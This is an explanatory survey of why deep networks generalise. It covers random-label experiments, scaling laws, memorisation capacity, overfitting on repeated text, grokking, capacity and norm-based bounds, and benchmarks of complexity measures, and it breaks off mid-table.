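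Another commenter suspected that early networks did overfit, and stopped only because researchers worked hard to prevent it. That work can't be the full explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues switched off three standard techniques for reducing overfitting. The networks did slightly worse on new images but still very well.

### Between a test set and a general theory

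A test set gives a better estimate of a network's error on new data than any formal model could, so correct predictions of that error can't be the only reason to want a formal model. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then a researcher at Google Brain, told the magazine Communications of the ACM that performance on held-out data is a precise measure but "essentially silent" as an explanation. An engineer who measures a 5% error on 1,000 new emails knows how good her spam filter is, but not why, or what the error would be with twice as many weights or half as many training emails.

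General theories that ignore the details of the data have the opposite weakness, and Dziugaite said that they can't explain deep learning in practice. Suppose a network can fit 50,000 training emails perfectly whether their labels are real or come from coin tosses. A bound that depends only on the size of the network, the number of examples and the training error is the same in both cases. The true error with coin-toss labels is 50%, so a valid bound must be at least 50% in both cases, even if the network's true error with real labels is 3%.

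Dziugaite concluded that a satisfactory theory would have to use some facts about the data, but far fewer than a full set of test answers, and predict the error of networks that nobody has trained yet. It would also have to apply widely. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* rules out explanations that depend on a particular non-linearity or make sense only for classification into a few classes.

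How exact the predictions need to be is a matter of dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote a textbook by Hardt and Recht, who treat it as an open question what a successful theory of generalisation should do and think that even a qualitative one may be useful. Simon and colleagues want more than that. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", by analogy with mechanics in physics, and they set out seven goals for it:

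| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fundamental | It starts from the training procedure itself and eventually explains any temporary assumptions |
| Mathematical | It makes unambiguous quantitative statements |
| Predictive | Simple, repeatable measurements support its claims |
| Comprehensive | It covers training, internal representations and final weights in one picture, without trying to describe every detail |
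| Intuitive | It is simple and makes deep learning less mysterious |
| Useful | It helps engineers choose training settings and design datasets, and supports work on AI safety |
| Humble | It states clearly where it stops working |

Generalisation isn't on the list by name. A theory of curvature during training could be predictive in this sense without covering test error, but it would not be comprehensive on its own. This seems a better standard than Hubinger's for judging partial theories, since a correct account of one part of training can meet it while leaving out another.

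A theorist could use the goal of humility to excuse any failure. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and the addition experiment, with its small network and artificial task, might be one of them. Such limits are harmless if the theorist states them before the experiment. Some come from the definition of generalisation. The computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out in Communications of the ACM that the mathematical definition assumes samples from a fixed distribution, but real datasets are not produced that way.

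As the amount of training data n grows, the loss of large networks falls roughly in proportion to n^(−α), where the exponent α depends on the task. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data reduces the loss by about 21%, and if α is 0.3, it halves the loss. Simon and colleagues also say that a decisive test of any theory of this relationship is whether it can predict α from measurements of the data, the network and the training method before anyone has trained the networks. This test would be hard to pass by fitting the theory to results already known. When they wrote in April 2026, no theory could predict α reliably in realistic settings.

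## The observations a formal model should reproduce

Matching a single test error is weak evidence for a formal model, because many different models could do so. Experiments provide a stronger test when they change one thing at a time, such as the labels, the number of training examples or the design of the network, because a model can then be wrong about the size or even the direction of each effect.

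Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list seven properties that a theory of test error should have. They want the predicted error to rise and fall with the true error when the dataset, the number of training examples, the architecture (the network's arrangement of layers and connections) or the training procedure changes. For example, a given network usually makes more mistakes on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still more if some training labels are wrong. They also want the prediction to be close to the true error, practical to compute, and rigorous, meaning that it comes with a theorem whose assumptions hold for the case at hand.

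These seven conditions can't be enough for an explanation, because measuring the error on a test set satisfies all of them. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) adds the condition that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had. Measuring test error fails this condition because it uses labels that the network never saw in training.

In some of Nagarajan's experiments, two copies of a network, trained with different random choices, labelled the same new images. The proportion of images on which they disagreed was very close to their test error. Counting disagreements therefore gives an estimate of the error without the correct labels, but it doesn't explain the error. A formal model should reproduce this match, but even the uniform count of functions does that. In the addition example, two functions drawn at random disagree on 19,998 out of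 every 19,999 unseen sums, and each is wrong on the same proportion. The uniform count still gets the error itself badly wrong, so a model should reproduce several observations together.

Nagarajan is more tolerant of loose bounds than Valle-Pérez and Louis. Suppose a bound on the generalisation gap is 400% for 10,000 training examples and 200% for 40,000. Both values are vacuous, but if the measured gap also halves, from 10 percentage points to 5, the bound has the right trend. Nagarajan would count this in the bound's favour, and considers the trend with training-set size more fundamental than the small effects of other settings. Some published bounds fail even this test, because they grow as the training set does while the measured error falls.

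### True labels and random labels

The best-known experiment on generalisation changes only the labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the results without the usual techniques for reducing overfitting:

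| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every connection between neighbouring layers.

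The random labels took only slightly longer to fit. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without any change to its settings. Networks could fit random labels even when random noise replaced the photographs.

An inability to memorise therefore can't explain why networks generalise well. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so fitting any labels for 50,000 photographs takes only 103,072 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has. A formal model must explain why the same network and training procedure give a test error of 14% with one set of labels and 90% with the other.

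Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. If half of the photographs each get a random label from the ten classes, about 55% of the dogs still have the label "dog" and about 5% have the label "frog". A method that learned the most common label for each kind of picture could therefore still do well. The networks fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, and their test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels, towards the 90% expected from guessing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fitting wrong labels from the effect of having fewer right ones, but a model that predicts the same test error with and without label noise is false.

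### Learning curves

Test error often falls as a power of the number of training examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis, citing several large experimental studies, report that the exponent depends mainly on the data and only weakly on the architecture, and that more complex datasets have smaller exponents. This dependence on the data is hard for classical bounds to match. A bound proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples has an exponent of 1/2 for every dataset, so it predicts that ten times as much data always cuts the gap between training and test error by a factor of about 3.2.

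For language models, researchers usually measure loss per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The standard formula is the Chinchilla law, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, write as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor that represents the unpredictability of language itself, and A, B and the two exponents come from fitting the formula to experiments.

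To predict a language model's loss, a theory must predict both the floor that the loss approaches as computation grows and the rate at which the loss falls towards it. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with 34 million to 344 million weights, giving each 20 tokens per weight. Their fitted floor was 2.365, and the loss above the floor was proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power −0.317. Ten times as much computation therefore roughly halves the loss above the floor, but lowers a total loss of 2.93 only to about 2.64.

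Other learning curves are flat at first. The addition networks did no better than guessing until they had about 500 training problems, then improved quickly. A complete model would have to predict where this improvement begins.

### Architectures, optimisers and bad solutions

The number of weights and the training error together don't determine test error. In the table above, the small Inception network and the fully connected one have similar numbers of weights and both interpolate, but their test accuracies differ by 33 percentage points.

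Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, made a similar comparison with a linear model. Its inputs were pixel brightness values and the products of pairs of these values, which gave it 298,369 weights. They used SGD to train it and a convolutional network with 269,722 weights on CIFAR-10. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the linear model classified only 49% of the test images correctly, compared with 92% for the network. SGD and a large number of weights therefore don't guarantee good generalisation, and a formal model that uses only these two properties of the network can't explain the difference.

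The choice of optimiser seems to matter less. Huang and colleagues trained another convolutional network with 13 optimisation methods, two of which don't use gradients, and every version generalised far better than the linear model. Explicit regularisation (techniques added to discourage overfitting) also had a modest effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With random image cropping and weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, the small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy, about 3 points more than without them. A complete theory should predict these differences, but a theory that missed them could still account for most of the networks' generalisation.

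Even a good architecture can have weights that fit the training data but generalise badly. Huang and colleagues also produced the networks of this kind described earlier, which scored below 53%, against 98.5% for ordinary training, by "poisoning" the loss. On the training examples they used cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. On a separate set of examples from the same source they used −ln(1 − p), which is about 2.3 when p is 90% and about 0.1 when p is 10%. Training on the sum of the two losses therefore favours weights that classify the training examples correctly but misclassify other examples.

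Researchers trained a network normally on a two-class problem and, at regular intervals, started a poisoned run from its current weights. Each time, they found a nearby solution that generalised poorly, although the ordinary run ended at one that generalised well. They repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers, training an ordinary and a poisoned network with the same architecture, starting weights and settings. Both reached 100% on the training set, but the ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test set and the poisoned one 28.2%. More recently, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes poisoned solutions on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, found by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data.

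These experiments refute any model in which every solution a network can reach generalises well. A later section addresses the separate question of how much of the weight space the bad solutions fill.

### Memorisation and double descent

A formal model should also predict how much a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small language models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings. Each string had 64 tokens, chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so encoding it without the network takes 704 bits, or 11 bits per token. Encoding it with a trained network that gives the string a probability q takes only −log₂ q bits. The difference is how many bits the network has memorised about that string.

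As the researchers added more strings, the total levelled off at a maximum, the network's capacity. For a network with 6.86 million weights, this was about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 complete strings. Across networks of different widths and depths, doubling the storage for each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

The figure varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses a similar method on another family of transformers and finds 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits per weight for one adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished language model. That value may be too low, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading. Morris and colleagues likewise call their figures lower limits, since training may not find the best way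 to store the data. A formal model should therefore predict capacity for a given design and training procedure.

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as network capacity increases. The peak comes near the interpolation point, where the network is just large enough to fit the training set. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this pattern in 2019, as did Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. The classical account includes the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall. An account in which larger networks are always better leaves out the peak.

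Morris and colleagues found a similar peak while holding the network's size fixed and increasing the amount of data. The loss on new examples rose as the information in the training set approached the network's capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. This happened with both random strings and real text. One explanation they suggest is that a network with no room left to store each example separately has to use patterns that the examples share. Whatever the cause, more data made these networks worse over part of the range, so a simple power law can't describe the whole learning curve. (Kernel and linear models, which a later section covers, allow a mathematical derivation of such peaks.)

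Large language models are usually far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, while the floor in Chudnovsky and colleagues' fit corresponds to about 3.4 bits of unpredictability per token. The capacity figure is extrapolated from much smaller networks, but it would have to be more than a thousand times too low for the model to interpolate its training text. So the puzzle of how networks interpolate and still generalise doesn't arise in its usual form for such models, and a theory built for small image classifiers may not apply to them without changes.

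Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well an observer could tell, from a larger network's loss on a text, whether the text was in the training set. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. They fitted a curve relating the score to capacity divided by dataset size, then chose datasets for which the curve predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on new networks. The scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96 for a network with 1.56 billion weights, and 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98 for one with 124 million. These were risky predictions about networks that nobody had yet trained, and most were close, though the middle one for the smaller network was off by 0.09. The curve is an empirical formula with three fitted constants and doesn't explain why capacity has the value it does.

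### Overfitting on repeated text

Language models still overfit in the ordinary way if they are trained on the same text too many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the loss on new text fell over the first passes through the data, then rose. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers tuned the number of passes and the step size for each.

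Much stronger weight decay changed this. The best setting for the two largest networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with tuned settings the loss fell steadily as the networks grew, approaching an estimated limit of 3.43. Weight decay can therefore determine whether a larger network does better or worse, so a formal model that leaves it out can't predict even the direction of the effect of size.

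The Chinchilla law is an instructive failure here, because it always predicts success. It has no term that can make the loss rise with more training. If we count repeated tokens as if they were new, every additional pass should help. An earlier correction reduces the value of repeated tokens but never lets them do harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of networks for up to 16 passes and found that both formulas predicted too low a loss when there were many repetitions. In their simplest alternative, they add a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

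penalty = P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of weights, U is the number of different tokens and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the network or halving the amount of text doubles the penalty.

They then used each formula to choose a network size and number of passes for the same 500 million tokens and computing budget, and trained the resulting networks. The Chinchilla law gave 700 million weights and ten passes, while a more detailed version of their own formula gave 2.2 billion weights and three passes. In the simplest version of their formula, the penalties for these choices are 12.6P and 8.8P, so the larger network should overfit less because it makes fewer passes over the text. The larger network reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network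 is choosing between, so lower is better.) Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduced P by about 70%, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' results.

Repeating some of the training text can do harm even when most of the text is new. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained networks on data in which 90% of the tokens came from text used once and the other 10% came from a smaller pool repeated many times. They kept these proportions fixed and varied the size of the pool. A large pool repeated a few times did little harm, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times usually did less harm than a pool of intermediate size. For the network with 344 million weights, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. The resulting loss matched what a network trained without repetition would have reached with two thirds of the computation.

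For smaller networks, the worst pool was smaller and the worst number of repetitions was higher, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of weights. The peak can't simply mark the point at which the pool fills the network's memory, because even at 20 bits per token, 4.5 million tokens contain 90 million bits, and 344 million weights could hold over a billion at Morris and colleagues' rate. Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained a similar peak in a linear regression that sees only some of the relevant inputs, so the effect may not be specific to transformers.

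These results do not set a fixed limit on repetition. In the language-model experiments in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), the number of useful passes increased with the amount of data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a later stage of training, in which an already trained language model learns from long worked solutions. It found that many passes over a small set of solutions could work better than one pass over a larger set, for the same number of training steps. A formal model that predicts harm from every repetition would also be wrong.

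### Changes after the training data fit

Test error can change a great deal after a network has fitted its training set. The standard example of grokking comes from Alethea Power and colleagues, who in 2022 trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. The network fitted its half of the table within about 1,000 steps, but it needed close to a million to get the other half right. For most of that time, an observer would have called it a clear case of overfitting. (Morris and colleagues use the word "grokking" more loosely, for the improvement that begins when the data exceed a network's capacity.)

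Training longer can help in some settings, but it can do harm in adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to make the network fail. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported in 2020 that the error on altered test images typically reached its lowest point partway through training and then rose, while the training error continued to fall. Stopping early gave much better results.

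Both observations are hard to explain with a model that starts from a prior and discards every function that fails to fit the training set. Power and colleagues' network fitted the same examples after 1,000 steps and after a million, so the model gives the same distribution of functions for both times. Yet the network got most of the unseen answers wrong at 1,000 steps and nearly all of them right at a million. A defender can reply that the distribution describes only networks that have trained for long enough, but then has to specify, before seeing the test error, how long is enough.

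### A checklist

The table below turns these observations into tests. "Data" marks the effects of changing the examples or their labels, and "training" marks facts about the network and the procedure. It's worth recording whether a formal model agrees with each observation, contradicts it or makes no prediction about it. The list leaves out rigour and ease of computation because they are properties of a theory, and experiments on networks can't measure them.

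| No. | Observation | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same network can fit true and random labels, but generalises only with true ones | Qualitative | Data |
| 2 | Harder datasets and noisier labels give higher test error | Qualitative | Data |
| 3 | Repeating text can raise the loss on new text, often most at an intermediate number of repetitions | Qualitative | Data |
| 4 | Networks can interpolate and still generalise well without explicit regularisation | Qualitative | Training |
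| 5 | Architectures with similar numbers of weights can differ widely in test error, and optimisers usually differ less | Qualitative | Training |
| 6 | Solutions that fit the training set but generalise badly lie close to the path of SGD, which ordinarily avoids them | Qualitative | Training |
| 7 | Test error can peak near the interpolation point and fall again, and strong regularisation can restore steady improvement with size | Qualitative | Training |
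| 8 | After interpolation, further training can greatly improve generalisation or damage it | Qualitative | Training |
| 9 | Test error often falls as a power of the number of examples, with an exponent that depends mainly on the dataset | Quantitative | Data |
| 10 | The small Inception network has a test error of about 14% on CIFAR-10 with true labels and 90% with random ones | Quantitative | Data |
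| 11 | Two separately trained copies of a network disagree on new images about as often as each is wrong | Quantitative | Training |
| 12 | Small GPT-style transformers memorise about 3.5 to 4 bits per weight, and some other designs less | Quantitative | Training |
| 13 | The penalty for repeating text grows with the number of weights per different token, and strong weight decay cuts it by about 70% | Quantitative | Training |

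## Capacity bounds and complexity measures

Networks that can fit random labels are a serious problem for the oldest formal models of generalisation. These models measure the capacity of the whole class of functions that a network can compute, without predicting which function training will find. They guarantee a small gap between training and test error if that capacity is small compared with the number of training examples.

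### Counting functions

The simplest capacity bound uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a class contains 1,000 functions that each mislabel 20% of all emails. The chance that a given one labels all 50 randomly chosen training emails correctly is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 1,000 does so is at most about 1.4%.

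The first section's limit of (ln H + ln 20)/n on the error of a network that fits all n training examples comes from applying the same rule to the H functions that the network can compute. A network with one million weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^32,000,000 functions, so ln H is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 training examples, the limit on the error rate is

(22,180,710 + 3) / 50,000 ≈ 440,

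or 44,000%. This is vacuous, and it would stay vacuous until the training set had more than 22 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the bound rules something out only for networks with fewer than about 2,250 such weights. If the network makes some training mistakes, a similar argument limits the gap to the square root of (ln H + ln 20)/(2n), which is about 15 here, or 1,500%.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the number of functions with the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways (unless the points lie on one line), but they can't divide any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. An infinite class can therefore have a small capacity. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan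 and Kolter, 2019) gives a bound on the gap that grows like dh/√n for a network of depth d and width h trained on n examples. Without constants, this is about 21, or 2,100%, for five layers of 1,024 units and 60,000 examples. If a network can fit any labels for its training examples, its VC dimension is at least as large as the training set, and bounds based on the VC dimension then don't exclude any possible gap.

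Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. We give each input xᵢ a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, find the function h in the class that agrees best with these labels, and average over many rounds of coin tosses:

R = average of max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ).

Rademacher complexity, R, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Each input is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and a function's agreement with the labels is the fraction it matches minus the fraction it misses. R is the best agreement any function in the class achieves, averaged over the coin flips. For example, if there are two inputs and the class has only two functions, one always +1 and the other always −1, the best agreement is 1 when the coins match and 0 when they don't, so R is 1/2. The gap between test and training error is at most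 R plus a small term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. But a network that can fit every random labelling has R = 1, so the bound allows a gap of 100%. R also doesn't depend on the true labels, so it is the same for the network trained on true labels, which has 14% test error, and for its copy trained on random labels, which has 90%.

### Norms, margins and the size of the training set

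Theorists responded by looking for a smaller class of functions. SGD might reach only some of the functions a network can compute, such as those with small weights, and a bound for that class could be much lower.

This approach works for some simpler models. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training examples. The VC dimension of linear classifiers grows with the number of input features, so a VC bound gets worse as we add features. A bound based on the margin, measured relative to the spread of the data, doesn't depend on the number of features, so it can explain why a classifier with far more weights than training examples generalises well.

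For deep networks, the corresponding bounds use the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch any input. If each of five layers can stretch an input threefold, the whole network can stretch it by at most 3^5 = 243. Leaving out factors that depend on the network's shape and the size of the inputs, Nagarajan and Kolter write one such bound as

(product of spectral norms × distance from the starting weights) / (margin × √n),

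where the distance is relative to the spectral norms, and the margin is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the highest other score.

They measured these quantities in a network with five layers of 1,024 units. They trained it on different numbers of MNIST digits, one example per step, until it classified 99% of the training digits correctly with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). But the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, so the √n in the denominator could not cancel it, and the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the test error by about 63% but made the bounds almost five times as large.

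Better constants, which defenders of loose bounds often say are possible, would not fix this failure because they would not change the direction of the trend. Defenders also often say that a bound is meant to show qualitative behaviour, but the direction of the trend is part of that behaviour. The trend does depend on the training settings, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

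One possible explanation is that a network's boundary between classes is simple but its scores have large bumps around the training examples, which would inflate its norms without changing the labels it predicts. Nagarajan looked for this effect but didn't find strong evidence that it was the cause.

### A learner that generalises without uniform convergence

The bounds so far all rely on uniform convergence, meaning they hold for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case where no choice of class can make such a bound useful, even though the learner generalises almost perfectly.

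Each input in the example has two parts. The first part points in one direction for the label +1 and in the opposite direction for −1, so it reveals the label. The second part is noise, made up of D random numbers unrelated to the label. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each of n training examples. Its weights on the first part then point in the right direction, and its weights on the second part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

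With the chosen scales, the first part always contributes 4 to the score for the correct label. On a new example, the noise adds or subtracts a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If n is 1,000 and D is 4,096,000, this is 0.5, so the noise would have to be eight standard deviations from zero to change the predicted label, and the test error is practically zero. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 towards the correct label because that example's own noise is part of the weights, which brings the total score to about 36.

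If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and leave the first part and the labels unchanged, the score for the correct label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

A uniform-convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every function in the class. It can't exclude the reversed version of every training set, because every dataset is the reversed version of another. So the class must contain a function with a true error near 0% and an error of 100% on a dataset that the bound covers, and the bound has to allow a difference of nearly 100% between the two errors. This holds even if the class contains only functions that the learner actually produces, all of which have a tiny test error.

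Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these new points. They conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities hardly affect test error, but they make uniform convergence bounds too loose to be useful.

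### Replies to the construction

The classifier does much worse than usual on the strange dataset in this argument, whereas overfitting means that the true error is much higher than the training error. A bound that limited only overfitting might therefore avoid this problem, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result doesn't cover such one-sided bounds. But they know of no easy way to make existing techniques one-sided, and they show that even the PAC-Bayes bounds described in the next section, which people usually state in a one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

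A more constructive reply is to apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned function with a surrogate, a related function that may fit the training data less well but belongs to a class with a useful bound. Suppose the learned function has a training error of 0% and a true error of 12%, and the surrogate has 9% and 11%. The gap of the learned function is then the sum of three differences:

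(12 − 11) + (11 − 9) + (9 − 0) = 12 percentage points.

Uniform convergence is needed only to explain the middle term, the surrogate's gap of 2 points. Negrea and colleagues study linear regression with more unknowns than equations, and their surrogate is the solution that training would have found from noise-free labels. They prove that uniform convergence fails for the actual solution but works for this surrogate.

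In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, an obvious surrogate is the classifier without its noise weights, which has very few weights left. They had already considered this surrogate and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues' method is consistent with this objection, since it divides the generalisation gap into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that needs other tools. Uniform convergence can therefore still help explain deep learning, but these examples give good reason to doubt that it can be the whole explanation.

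Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, report that Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2023 that overparameterised models cannot have uniformly tight bounds, meaning bounds that are close to the true error on every learning problem. Suppose a network has fitted its training emails and we calculate a bound from the network and those emails alone. The network's true error is close to 0% if the correct labels of all other emails match its answers, and close to 100% if they are all the opposite. The network and the training set are the same in both cases, so the bound is too, and it must be very loose in the first case to be valid in the second. A bound that is tight for realistic data must therefore be loose or false for some other data.

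### Measures of trained networks

A bound might rank networks correctly even if its value isn't a realistic error rate. Researchers therefore also test complexity measures, which are numbers that should be lower for networks with smaller generalisation gaps. Some are derived from bounds by removing the constants, and others come from experience. A measure can use the trained weights and the training data, but not held-out examples.

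Many complexity measures are norms, which describe the overall size of the weights. The simplest is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the network f(x) = abx, this norm is about 1.4 for a = b = 1 and about 10 for a = 10, b = 0.1, although both settings compute f(x) = x. The path norm avoids this problem. To calculate it, we square every weight, feed the network an input of ones, add up its outputs and take the square root. For f(x) = abx this gives |ab|, which is 1 in both cases.

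Sharpness measures how sensitive the training error is to changes in the weights. A network is sharp if a small change makes it misclassify many training examples, and flat if even large changes have little effect on the training error. One version measures the effect of the most harmful change of a given size, and another measures the effect of random changes, as PAC-Bayes bounds do.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and optimiser, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the remaining training loss could predict the generalisation gap. With repeats and a second dataset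 of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the proportion of network pairs the measure ranks correctly minus the proportion it ranks incorrectly. A pair is ranked correctly if the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives about 0, and a reversed ranking gives −1. A τ of 0.4 means the measure ranks about 70% of pairs correctly.

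A high τ can be misleading if one setting affects both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues describe a measure that depends only on a network's depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. In their experiments it would have a respectable τ of 0.362. So they also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure would score only 0.11 on this average.

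Their third score is how much information the measure gives about the gap when some of the settings are already known. Jiang and colleagues calculated this for every choice of up to two known settings and kept the lowest value, on a scale from 0 to 1. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which announced a contest to predict generalisation, adopted this score and gives the learning rate and depth as an example of known settings.

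| Measure | Rank correlation, all pairs | Average when one setting varies | Information beyond known settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Size of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.005 |
| PAC-Bayes, random changes | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.023 |
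| Sharpness, worst change | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| Sharpness, changes scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| True gap with random errors of about 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The best measure of sharpness in the table ranked about 74% of pairs correctly, slightly better than the true gap with random errors added. The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs incorrectly. Its theorem is still true, since a gap can be small even when its upper limit is large, but low spectral norms can't be the reason some of these networks generalise better than others. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is one source of the reversal, because more dropout usually reduced the gap while the norms grew. The bound's score of 0.036 in the last column ignores the direction of the relationship, so it doesn't show that the bound ranked networks correctly.

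### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to judging measures by their average success, writing that "a satisfying theory cannot simply predict well on average". They proposed scoring each measure by its worst result over a family of experimental settings. For example, a measure that ranks networks correctly in 19 out of 20 settings and is always wrong in the last one has an average success rate of 95%, which hides a flaw in the theory behind it.

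One study tested 24 measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the house-number images, varying the width, depth, learning rate and number of training examples to give more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. In the worst case, no measure did better than chance. For every measure, there was at least one change where it always wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink.

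They then looked at each kind of change separately. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. None was consistently reliable for changes in width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures were reliable in a large share of those settings. Norms did best when the learning rate changed. The result for training data seems to conflict with Nagarajan and Kolter's, but theirs came from training with batches of a single example, where the bounds behave worst.

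A worst-case score depends on which experiments the researchers include, and any theory will fail somewhere if the experiments are varied enough. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, so they require success only across a carefully chosen family of settings. This worst-case test is stricter than an average and more informative, because each failure identifies a particular setting that researchers can investigate.

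### Small changes in training

If a small change in training hardly affects a network's test error, a good measure of generalisation should hardly change either. Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if its value or trend changes substantially anyway. They ran three stress tests to examine how measures respond to the training settings, to continued training and to the difficulty of the data.

For the first test, they trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They concentrated on the path norm because many researchers consider it the best of the norms, and it did have the highest τ of the norms in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. These are the results for three versions of the training procedure (Adam is a common alternative to SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately):

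| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
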